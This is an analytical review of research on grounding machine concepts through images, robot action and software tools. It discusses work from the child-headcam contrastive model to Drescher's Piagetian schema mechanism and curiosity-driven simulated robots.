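No child sees 400 million captioned pictures, so Vong, Wang and colleagues tried contrastive learning on a small part of one child's experience in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera the child wore between 6 and 25 months of age. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The image network first learned from the video without words. The model then learned to match frames with what someone was saying at the time, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?"

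In the test, the model was given a word and chose one of four pictures, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some pictures came from the child's video, while others showed single objects on a white background. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Child's own video (22 concepts) | New pictures (64 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6 | 34.7 |
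| Same, but with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same, but with an untrained image network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6 | 90.7 |

Shuffling kept the same pictures and sentences but removed the connection between them, and a model trained on the shuffled data did little better than guessing. The original model must therefore have learned from which words and sights occurred together. It came close to CLIP on pictures of the child's own surroundings but was far behind on new pictures, so it had learned what this child's balls and buckets looked like much better than what balls and buckets look like in general. Some of the 64 words were also very rare in the recordings, such as "kayak" and "pizza", which occurred only three times each.

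The model's failure on "hand" shows that contrastive learning can connect a word to the wrong thing, even in a shared space. People said the word mostly when the child was playing with sand, and the model linked it with sand. A child has other evidence about what "hand" means because she can feel her own hands move.

The model never acted, but it may have benefited from the child's actions. The child decided where to look and what to pick up, which affected what was in view when an adult spoke. Vong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their model also had the advantage of written transcripts, whereas children have to find the words in a stream of sound.

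Later work has tested how far the result depends on this child and this procedure. Vong and Lake used automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate models on each child's recordings. All the models learned to link words to things, and differences between the children's recordings mattered more than the design of the network. Another criticism is that the original model went through the same video many times, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a model can still learn useful links when it takes in the recordings as a single stream, in the order the child experienced them.

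*Objects Before Words* (2026) identifies two remaining difficulties. An object may come into view shortly after someone names it, and it may be one of many things in the frame. To address these, the paper proposes adding training that follows objects across several nearby frames.

These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn from a small amount of data to link common words with images. But a model trained only on text can't take a test that requires choosing a picture, so the results don't show whether training on images also makes it easier to learn the rest of a word's meaning, such as that a bucket holds water.

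### How a network learns to use a scene

A model that learns by predicting words has no direct instruction to match "book" with a book. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the researchers traced how small networks come to make this connection anyway. (This is not the team that trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings.)

Their first experiment used transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes such as "takes book from mother". They gave the network one symbol for "book" in these notes and an unrelated symbol for "book" in speech, so it had to learn that the two go together, as it would with words from two different languages.

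To test this, the researchers gave the network a note about someone asking for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this", and measured the surprisal of "book" as the next spoken word. Surprisal is −log of the probability that the network assigns to a word. They then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured the surprisal of "book" again. If the probability of "book" is 0.2 after the matching note and 0.05 after the other one, the surprisals differ by log 4, or about 1.39. They averaged these differences over 100 nouns, each in ten contexts and with 99 mismatched words.

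The difference grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older type. At first, the transformers did best on nouns whose two symbols often occurred close together in the training text. This relationship later weakened while the average difference kept growing. Wu, Ma and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence can't fully explain what the networks learned. But the transformers may just have needed more training to learn the rarer pairs, which would also weaken the relationship.

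The researchers found stronger evidence inside the network. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. In a 12-layer network, several heads in the middle layers carried information from the word in the note to the point where the network was about to predict its spoken counterpart. Switching off these heads, about seven on average, raised the surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which makes the right word roughly half as likely. Switching off the same number of other randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76. So the network used the information these heads carried.

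They repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. The picture vectors came from an image network trained without text, and they made the mismatched pictures by using an image generator to replace the object being discussed. The model again predicted the right word more easily when the object was there, though the effect was somewhat smaller. Switching off the heads that brought information from the object's part of the picture raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

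"Grounding" means different things in the two experiments. In the first, the notes are also words that people wrote, so the network only connects symbols to other symbols. Harnad's learner with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could do that. Wu and colleagues accept that this experiment can also count as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect to each other. In the second experiment, the network connects words to patterns of light that a camera recorded, which is closer to the sensing part of sensorimotor grounding.

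They also say they follow Harnad in looking for causes and not just correlations. Their interventions show that information about the picture causes the network to expect the word. But whether the picture vectors are about books is a separate question, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that linking a word to an image doesn't answer it.

### The same language model before and after images

If learning from pictures changes a model's concepts, the change should also show when the model is given only text. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions that other developers had further trained with images. They asked the models about categories, such as whether a dog is a mammal.

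They converted 1,342 labelled scenes into written descriptions. One description might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard, followed by a question about whether there are any dogs in the scene. Other versions of the question replaced "dogs" with broader categories, such as "canines", "mammals" or "animals". Each question came with four others about things not in the scene, such as fruits, and a model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. There were 148,020 questions altogether.

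The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs, although neither version saw a picture during the test. To check whether the image-trained models had memorised the answers, the researchers gave them the original questions without the descriptions. The models got 49% to 60% right without the descriptions and 89% to 99% right with them. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers next tested whether the models' knowledge of categories had changed.

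| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking directly, for example, "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" | Both versions did similarly well in most pairs |
| Comparing how the two versions arrange words for things | Representational similarity of at least 0.95 in every pair |
| Comparing each version's arrangement with WordNet, a dictionary organised by category | 0.38 to 0.43 for both versions |
| Testing whether words such as "dog" were closer to their broader categories than to unrelated ones | No advantage for the image-trained version in any pair |

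Qin and colleagues found more of a difference in how one pair, Qwen2.5 and its image-trained version, represented words in context. In the image-trained version, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question better predicted whether the model would answer correctly. That version also separated questions about a true category of the object more clearly from questions about a false one. They conclude that training with images mostly improves how a model uses its knowledge of categories and changes the knowledge itself much less.

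This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for one part than the other. Image training starts from a finished language model, so the word vectors will stay much the same unless something in the training changes them. A similarity of 0.95 therefore shows that the models could improve without rearranging their word vectors, but the pictures may still have contained new information. A model trained on pictures and text together from the start might have arranged its word vectors differently.

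The improvement may also come from something other than the pictures. Image training adds a lot of text, such as captions, questions and answers. In one of the two pairs with the clearest improvement, only the image-trained model had learned to follow instructions. Practice with the same questions is a less likely explanation. LLaVA-1.5 had trained on the collection that the test questions came from, yet it was the only model that did not improve. The image-trained version of Qwen2.5 improved a great deal without having trained on that collection.

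A greater tendency to answer "no" could also raise the scores. In about 40% of the sets, "no" is the right answer to all five questions, because the original question asks about something false, such as a green boat when the boat is white. But the two versions usually did equally well on the direct questions, where the right answer to one question in each set is "yes". This makes a general shift towards "no" less likely.

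Qin and colleagues also tested whether performance was related to visual similarity. Horses look much like other equines, for example, while fish and mammals look very different even though both are vertebrates. Among the questions on which the image-trained Qwen2.5 did better than its text-only partner, it did best when members of the broader category looked like the object in question. The estimated effect was 0.52 for the image-trained model and 0.23 for the text-only one, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17. Only the first effect was statistically reliable, but chance could explain the difference between the two. The result merits further study but doesn't yet explain why images help.

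### Which of three things is the odd one out?

Categories are fairly easy to learn from text, because people often write that dogs are animals. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a broader task, choosing the odd one out of three objects. The third object affects how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the human data, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

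Du and colleagues used 4.7 million groups of three objects, about 0.44% of all those the 1,854 objects can form. For these groups, 12,340 people had already made choices from photographs. The researchers gave the same groups to Gemini Pro Vision, a multimodal model, as photographs, and to ChatGPT-3.5, a text model, as object names and short descriptions.

To find out what the choices depended on, the researchers gave each object a weight of zero or more on each of a set of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is calculated by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the products. The odd one out is the object outside the most similar pair. Here is a made-up example.

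| Object | Food | Vehicle | Tool | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The tomato and the fire engine have a similarity of 1 because both are red, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the hammer is the odd one out. Without the red dimension, there would be no reason to pick any of the three as the odd one out. But if bread, with a food weight of 2, replaced the hammer, the fire engine would be the odd one out with or without red. A model can therefore agree with people about many groups and still lack one of the dimensions they use.

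A computer fitted the weights to the choices, and people then named each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 from the human data.

| Measure | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that matched a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
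| Dimensions needed per object to explain nearly all that the full set could | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |

The multimodal model shared more dimensions with people than the text model did, including some for shape and texture, such as "round" and "grainy". But the text model was better at sorting objects into categories, so the multimodal model was not more human-like in every way. The standard for a match was also lenient, since it required only a correlation above 0.4, and at 0.4 one dimension accounts for just 16% of the variation in the other.

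Neither model had a dimension for red or black, though people had both. This is more surprising for Gemini, which was shown the colours. It suggests that a model can pick up a visual detail but give it less weight than people do when judging how similar things are.

The difference between the two models is hard to attribute to training on images, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini came from different companies and had different information during the test. The descriptions given to ChatGPT-3.5 came from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, where human authors had already picked out what matters about each object. This may have helped the model, particularly with categories. But a general description of cars doesn't include the colour of the car in the photograph, so people who chose by that colour used information that ChatGPT-3.5 never received.

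Du and colleagues accept that descriptions of the individual pictures would make a text model's choices more like people's. Some of Gemini's advantage therefore probably comes from seeing the pictures during the test rather than from learning from pictures beforehand. This also complicates their comparison with brain scans, in which Gemini's dimensions did better than ChatGPT-3.5's, because the people in the scanner were looking at photographs too. LLaMA3-70B had the same disadvantage in the odd-one-out test by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, because it also worked from written descriptions.

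### New information, better use or faster learning?

Images add information about what things look like. The child's-view model could pick out a ball in a picture, which requires connecting the word "ball" with how balls look. A text-trained model lacks that connection until someone gives it a way to take in pictures. Making the connection brings a model closer to people in one way of using the word, and in which things it counts as balls.

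There is less evidence that training on images changes which concepts a model treats as similar. In the best comparison so far, between matched pairs of models, the image-trained versions arranged words in nearly the same way as their counterparts. They were still better at using categories, so the training more likely made their existing knowledge easier to use. This result may not apply to shape and texture, which Qin and colleagues did not test in the same way.

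Both methods of joining pictures to words rely on what people say about the pictures. Contrastive learning trains a model to use visual details that help it find the right caption, and word prediction trains it to use details that help it predict the text. If a detail helps with neither, training does little to make the model use it, even if every photograph shows it. Photographs may therefore add less to a model's concepts than their level of detail suggests.

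Images seem to speed up some learning when there is little text, as Zhuang and colleagues found. But developers train large models on far more text than the text-only models in that study needed to catch up. This speedup may therefore help a great deal in explaining how children learn, but very little in predicting what a large model will eventually learn.

A fairer test of whether pictures add new information would train two models on the same captions, one with the right pictures and one with the pictures shuffled, much as Vong and colleagues did. Both models would then do the odd-one-out task from words alone. If the model trained with the right pictures agreed more with people, particularly when people chose by colour or shape, the difference could not be due to extra text or to seeing the objects during the test.

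## Does learning through action change a machine's concepts?

Piaget thought that knowing an object means knowing what one can do to it and how to undo those actions. He would have considered it a serious gap that a model trained on a million photographs of full and empty cups has never emptied one. His view is easier to test on machines than on children, because an experimenter can decide what a robot senses, which movements it can make, and whether it learns from its own attempts or from someone else's.

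### A program that experiments

In *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (1980), Gary Drescher, a computer scientist at MIT, outlined a program based on Piaget's account of infancy. He reported a partial version in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987) and a fuller one in his doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989). Robert Ramstad, also at MIT, rebuilt most of the program from Drescher's published descriptions to check that the results didn't depend on an unmentioned detail of the original code. *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) describes both the original program and the rebuilt one.

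The program controls a simulated robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot has a fixed body, a hand that can reach nine squares and a gaze that covers 25 squares at once. It has ten actions: moving the hand or the gaze in four directions each, grasping and letting go. About 140 on/off signals, called items, indicate things such as where the hand is and whether something is touching its fingers. The items have names only to help human readers. The program starts with no information about which items and actions are related.

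Drescher's schema mechanism stores what it learns in units called schemas, each with a context, an action and a result. For example, the context might be "something touching the fingers", the action "grasp" and the result "holding something". A schema predicts what would happen if the robot took the action, but doesn't by itself make the robot take it. Schemas closely resemble Piaget's schemes as von Glasersfeld reads them, with a situation, an activity and an expected result.

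Good units are hard to find because many results are rare and some changes aren't caused by the robot. For example, two objects in the grid move by themselves, on average once every 200 steps. The program therefore compares what happens after one action with what happens after all the others. The following invented counts for 1,000 steps show how it could discover grasping.

| Action | Times taken | Times the hand began to hold something |
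|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 100 | 9 |
| Any other action | 900 | 0 |

Grasping usually fails, but the hand never begins to hold anything without it, so the program creates a unit that links grasping to holding. If the hand had also begun to hold something after 81 of the other actions, it would have done so 9% of the time with or without grasping, and there would have been no evidence that grasping made a difference.

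The program then looks for a context in which the new unit works better. For each item, it divides the 100 grasps by whether that item was on or off beforehand. This is the division for the item that registers touch at the fingers.

| Before the grasp | Grasps | Grasps that ended with the hand holding something |
|---|---|---|
| Something touching the fingers | 10 | 9 |
| Nothing touching the fingers | 90 | 0 |

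Touch raises the success rate from 9% to 90%, so the program makes a new unit with touch as its context. It adds items to a context one at a time, which saves it from searching through every combination. (With 140 on/off items, there are more than 10⁴² of them.)

### An item for something out of sight

None of the original items registers an object that the robot isn't currently seeing or touching. Suppose the program has the unit "look left – see the object". The object moves among four positions, so the unit succeeds only about a quarter of the time, but its successes come in runs. If the object moves once every 200 steps on average, the chance that it stays in place for ten steps is about 0.995¹⁰, or 95%, so a robot that sees the object, looks away and looks back ten steps later will almost always find it again.

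The program tracks how often each unit succeeds when its previous attempt succeeded. If a unit is unreliable in general but reliable after a success, the program creates a new item to represent whatever condition makes it work. The item turns on when the robot looks left and sees the object, and it stays on after the robot looks away. Once it has been on for about as long as usual, it changes to "unknown" unless there is new evidence.

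In effect, the new item represents the object as still being there. Drescher emphasised that such an item is not just a logical combination of items the program already had. This seems right, because what the robot sees and feels can be the same whether the object is in its place or gone.

The new item is tied to a particular action, since it means roughly "looking left would work now". This resembles Piaget's interpretation of his son Laurent, who seemed to expect a rattle only as part of his own routine of shaking and grabbing. If the program invented another item from reaching for the same object, the two items would be separate at first, and the program would have to discover that they are related.

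The original program ran for about a day on a computer with more than 4,000 processors. According to Ramstad, it learned to grasp, to move its hand and gaze from place to place, and to centre an object in its view. It also learned that moving its hand leads to seeing the hand somewhere else. He says it appeared to gain "some idea of the concept of objects" and learned things in an order close to Piaget's. Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, notes that Drescher focused on the first five of Piaget's stages of infancy. This leaves out the sixth, when children can infer where an object has gone after it was moved while hidden.

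Ramstad's version produced similar results, but they are limited evidence about concepts. Only one of the two objects was within the hand's reach, so the grasping unit never had to apply to a second object. Drescher had also decided in advance what the robot could sense, including the division of the world into squares.

Ramstad's robot chose all its actions at random. If he had recorded its actions and signals and given the recording to a copy of the program, the copy would have made the same counts and invented the same items. A recording of the signals alone would not have been enough, because the program has to match each change with the action that came before it. So this program needs information about varied actions and their results, but it doesn't have to perform the actions itself.

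### An agent that copies a demonstrator

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, compared a network trained to produce actions with networks trained on text. The action-trained network controlled a simulated agent in a small room with coloured balls, boxes and keys. Each of the 108 instructions combined one of six phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" or "avoid") with one of six colours and one of three objects.

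A ready-made bot carried out these instructions in 10,000 recorded demonstrations. The network learned to predict the bot's action from the instruction and the agent's current view. Its word vectors contained no information about meaning before training. Afterward, the network succeeded in up to 95% of the escape tasks and 85% of the others.

The trained network turns each instruction into a single vector. For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi found the 15 others with the most similar vectors and counted how many were also among the nearest 15 in a language model. The overlap was 70% to 73% with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, though a table in the paper gives 68% to 70%. These three models overlapped with each other by 83% to 93%. The network's overlap was much lower with BERT, which also learned from text (35%), and with CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures (31%).

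Between ten and eleven of an instruction's 15 neighbours in one model were also among its 15 neighbours in the other. If the two models had nothing in common, about two would match by chance, since each neighbour would have a 15/107 (about 14%) probability of matching.

That is far above chance, but the instructions share words. "Pick up the red ball" shares its phrase and object with five other instructions, its phrase and colour with two, and its colour and object with five. A program that only counted matching parts would rank these 12 as the closest. Two such programs would therefore share at least 12 of the 15 neighbours, or 80%, which is more than the agent and the language models did. So a comparison with random vectors doesn't show that the models represent the meanings of the instructions in similar ways.

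The agreement also falls steeply when Milano and Nolfi count fewer neighbours. The last column of this table gives the calculated agreement if two models agreed on a group of 21 instructions and each picked its nearest neighbours from it at random.

| Neighbours counted | Agent's average agreement with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek | Chance | Random picks from the same 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
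| 5 | 25% | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | 47% | 9% | 48% |
| 15 | 69% | 14% | 71% |

The random picks match the results closely, so the agent and the language models may place each instruction in the same broad group but hardly agree on which members of that group are closest to it. Each opening phrase occurs in 18 instructions, so grouping instructions by their opening phrase could explain much of the pattern.

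Milano and Nolfi accept that the vocabulary was small and the world very simple. They contrast the "passive observation" of language models with an agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions. But their network learned only from the bot's recorded actions, so the experiment is evidence about training a network to produce actions, not about letting it learn by acting. It includes no human data, so it can't show whether either kind of training brings concepts closer to ours.

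### Robots rewarded for surprising themselves

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), simulated robots learned from their own attempts. Each had two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "watch red pillar", for a total of 180 commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120.

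A robot received a reward when it carried out the command. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, it also received a sentence naming what it had done. For example, a robot commanded to watch a red pillar might bump into a blue cone instead and be told that it had pushed a blue cone forward.

The robots also received a bonus for curiosity. Each robot had a network that predicted what it would sense next. If p is the network's estimate of the situation before a new observation and q is its estimate afterwards, the robot learned to choose actions that made this sum large:

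D(q‖p) + r + H

The first term measures how much the observation changed the estimate, r is the reward for carrying out the command, and H is larger when the robot's movements are more varied. If a pole falls just as predicted, q is almost the same as p and the bonus is close to zero. Training also improves the predictions, so the bonus for an action gradually disappears as its results become familiar.

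Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots in each condition. With curiosity about all their senses and the naming sentences, the robots carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands after 60,000 rounds of training. Robots trained without curiosity carried out 41% after the same number of rounds and 80.8% after twice as many. So curiosity made learning much faster but wasn't necessary for it.

The size of the vocabulary also mattered. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, robots trained on a third of the commands carried out only 29% of the others correctly. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a larger set of combinations helps a learner generalise. But the robots with the small vocabulary also practised each verb in fewer commands, an average of about four instead of ten, which may explain part of the difference.

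The robots' internal states also changed during training. Halfway through, the network arranged some verbs differently depending on the colour in the command. By the end, the arrangement was much the same for every colour, as one would expect if the robot had learned to separate the action from its object. A robot that does this is closer to having a concept of pushing than one that memorises each command separately.

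In another test, the researchers let a robot see only the start of a trial and then replaced its sensory input with its own predictions. The fully trained robot could still touch the top of a yellow pillar, but the same robot halfway through training wandered and predicted an object that wasn't there. Piaget described thinking as action that has become internal, and the trained robot has a simple version of this ability.

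But every robot in the experiment, curious or not, learned by acting. To find out what acting itself contributes, researchers could give each robot's recorded experience to a second robot that never chose its own actions, much as Held and Hein used one kitten's movements to carry another in a trolley. The second robot might learn the same arrangement of verbs and colours, since the recording would include everything the first robot sensed and did.

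### What a recording leaves out

This question matters in practice because many robots learn mainly from recordings. People steer a robot by remote control, and a network learns to imitate them. Hoffmann and Patni argue that such robots are only "weakly embodied".

A robot that learns from recordings can't try something and find out what happens. In this it is much like the kitten on the trolley, although it may have the advantage of recorded motor commands. These systems also usually leave out most of the body. One large project combined data from 22 kinds of robot and used a network to control them through seven numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening. The network sent new commands only three to ten times a second and ignored the forces involved. This simplification allows a single network to control very different robots. But for Hoffmann and Patni, embodiment means that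 a body's shape and materials help to produce its behaviour and determine what it senses, and the seven numbers capture very little of that.

The first reason is more important for concepts. Suppose the people steering a robot always grip glass cups firmly and paper cups gently, so that nothing breaks. A network could copy them perfectly without any information about what a firm grip does to a paper cup. A robot that chose its own grip would soon find out. But a recording of people steering the robot could also contain this information if some of them were careless, just as a recording of Ramstad's random robot would have contained everything his program needed. Choosing helps mainly because the learner can try whatever it knows least about, which probably explains why curiosity made Tinker and colleagues' robots learn faster.

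The second reason is partly that networks lack some senses. Without information about force, a network may be unable to tell a full cup from an empty one if it can't see inside. Adding touch sensors would help, but Hoffmann and Patni point out that there is "no touch on the Internet" to learn from, and that touch depends on movement. For example, a person has to run a finger over a surface to find out whether it is rough.

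Their argument is mainly about how to build better robots, and a clumsy robot could still have a good concept of a cup. But it does weaken a common inference against Piaget. A robot trained on recordings may have had little of the experience he thought important, so finding that its concepts are much like a language model's wouldn't be strong evidence that he was wrong.

### Should words come first or last?

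*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the order in which children and many robots learn. Children learn how things behave and then attach words to what they know. Developers of many robots start with a language model and add vision and action later.

Pezzulo and colleagues think robots would do better to start with a world model built through interaction, which represents hidden states of the world and how actions change them. In their example, a robot asked to "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" has to predict what different grips would do to the cup. This kind of prediction is close to what Piaget called the operative side of thinking.

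Much of Pezzulo and colleagues' evidence comes from brains. When an animal moves, for example, its brain uses a copy of the motor command to discount the sensations the movement causes, so what remains is more likely to come from the world. Drescher's program also separates the results of its own actions from other changes, but does so by counting. Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain cells that help rats find their way around. The same brain system shows a similar pattern of activity when people compare fictional characters by competence and popularity, which suggests that some abstract thinking reuses circuits for navigation.

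These findings make it plausible that human concepts depend on systems for action, but they are weaker evidence that a machine's concepts must depend on such systems too. Pezzulo and colleagues report that much of the navigation system is organised before an animal explores, and that movement then adjusts it to the surroundings. If evolution can supply that organisation, a machine might also get it from something other than its own movements. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some things, such as space, and that nobody yet knows which features of brains are essential.

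### Does robot training change a language model?

If acting matters, a language model's concepts should change when it learns to control a robot. The best test would compare the same model on text alone before and after robot training, as Qin and colleagues did for image training. The experiments with simulated robots can't show whether a language model's concepts change, because Tinker and colleagues, like Milano and Nolfi, trained the language parts of their networks from scratch. SayCan can't show this either, because the robot's successes and failures never change SayCan's language model.

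The result of such a test probably depends on what the robot has to do. If it picks up mugs and trophies with the same movement, its training will do little to separate the two concepts, but the difference will matter if it also has to serve tea. Networks can also lose old abilities when they train on a narrow new task, so a change in a model's concepts would not necessarily be an improvement. Researchers would need to check whether the model's concept of "cup" had become more consistent with human judgements, particularly about qualities such as weight and about hand actions, on which text-trained models have often done badly.

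### Do software tools count as action?

Many language models already act without a robot body. They run searches, edit files and execute programs, and what they do affects the information they get next.

Piaget's definition of a scheme seems to allow for action without a body, because it covers whatever someone can repeat and generalise in an action and doesn't mention muscles. Suppose a model looking for the cause of a program error deletes a line and the error disappears, then restores the line and the error returns. The model has made a change, reversed it and used the result as a test. Folders on a computer even have a structure like Piaget's group of displacements, since going into a folder and back out returns one to the starting point. Drescher's robot also existed only in software, so anyone who accepts its simulated hand as a way of acting needs a further reason to exclude a command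 that changes a real file.

Piaget thought that acting changes a learner's schemes, but running a command doesn't normally change a model's weights. The result affects only what the model does next in the same task. When a model is trained with tools, however, developers can reward it for successful commands, which changes its weights permanently.

A more serious objection is that the model has usually read about a command before running it. A child pushes things long before she learns the word "push", so her actions can help form the concept. The model's actions may only apply concepts it learned from text. They could still correct those concepts, for example when a command does something the manual didn't mention.

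Hoffmann and Patni wrote their criteria for robots, and software agents would do poorly on most of them. A software agent gets feedback from its surroundings, but it has no limbs whose shape or springiness makes a task easier, and no sensors that it has to move to feel something.

Whether tool use helps also depends on the concept. When a model renames a file, it acts on the file itself and not on a description of it. Training with such tools could therefore give a model a direct connection to files, folders and programs. But a search for "cup" mostly returns more sentences people have written about cups, so it gives the model little direct connection to cups themselves.

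Researchers could test whether acting changes a model's concepts by comparing them before and after training with software tools, using some words for software and some for household objects. If it does, the software concepts should change more, and in ways that reflect what the model has done. On many computers, for instance, the same command both moves and renames a file, so the model might come to treat moving and renaming as more alike. The experiment would also need a matched model that had read the same commands and results without choosing any of the commands. Programmers and people who have never typed a command could provide the human comparison.
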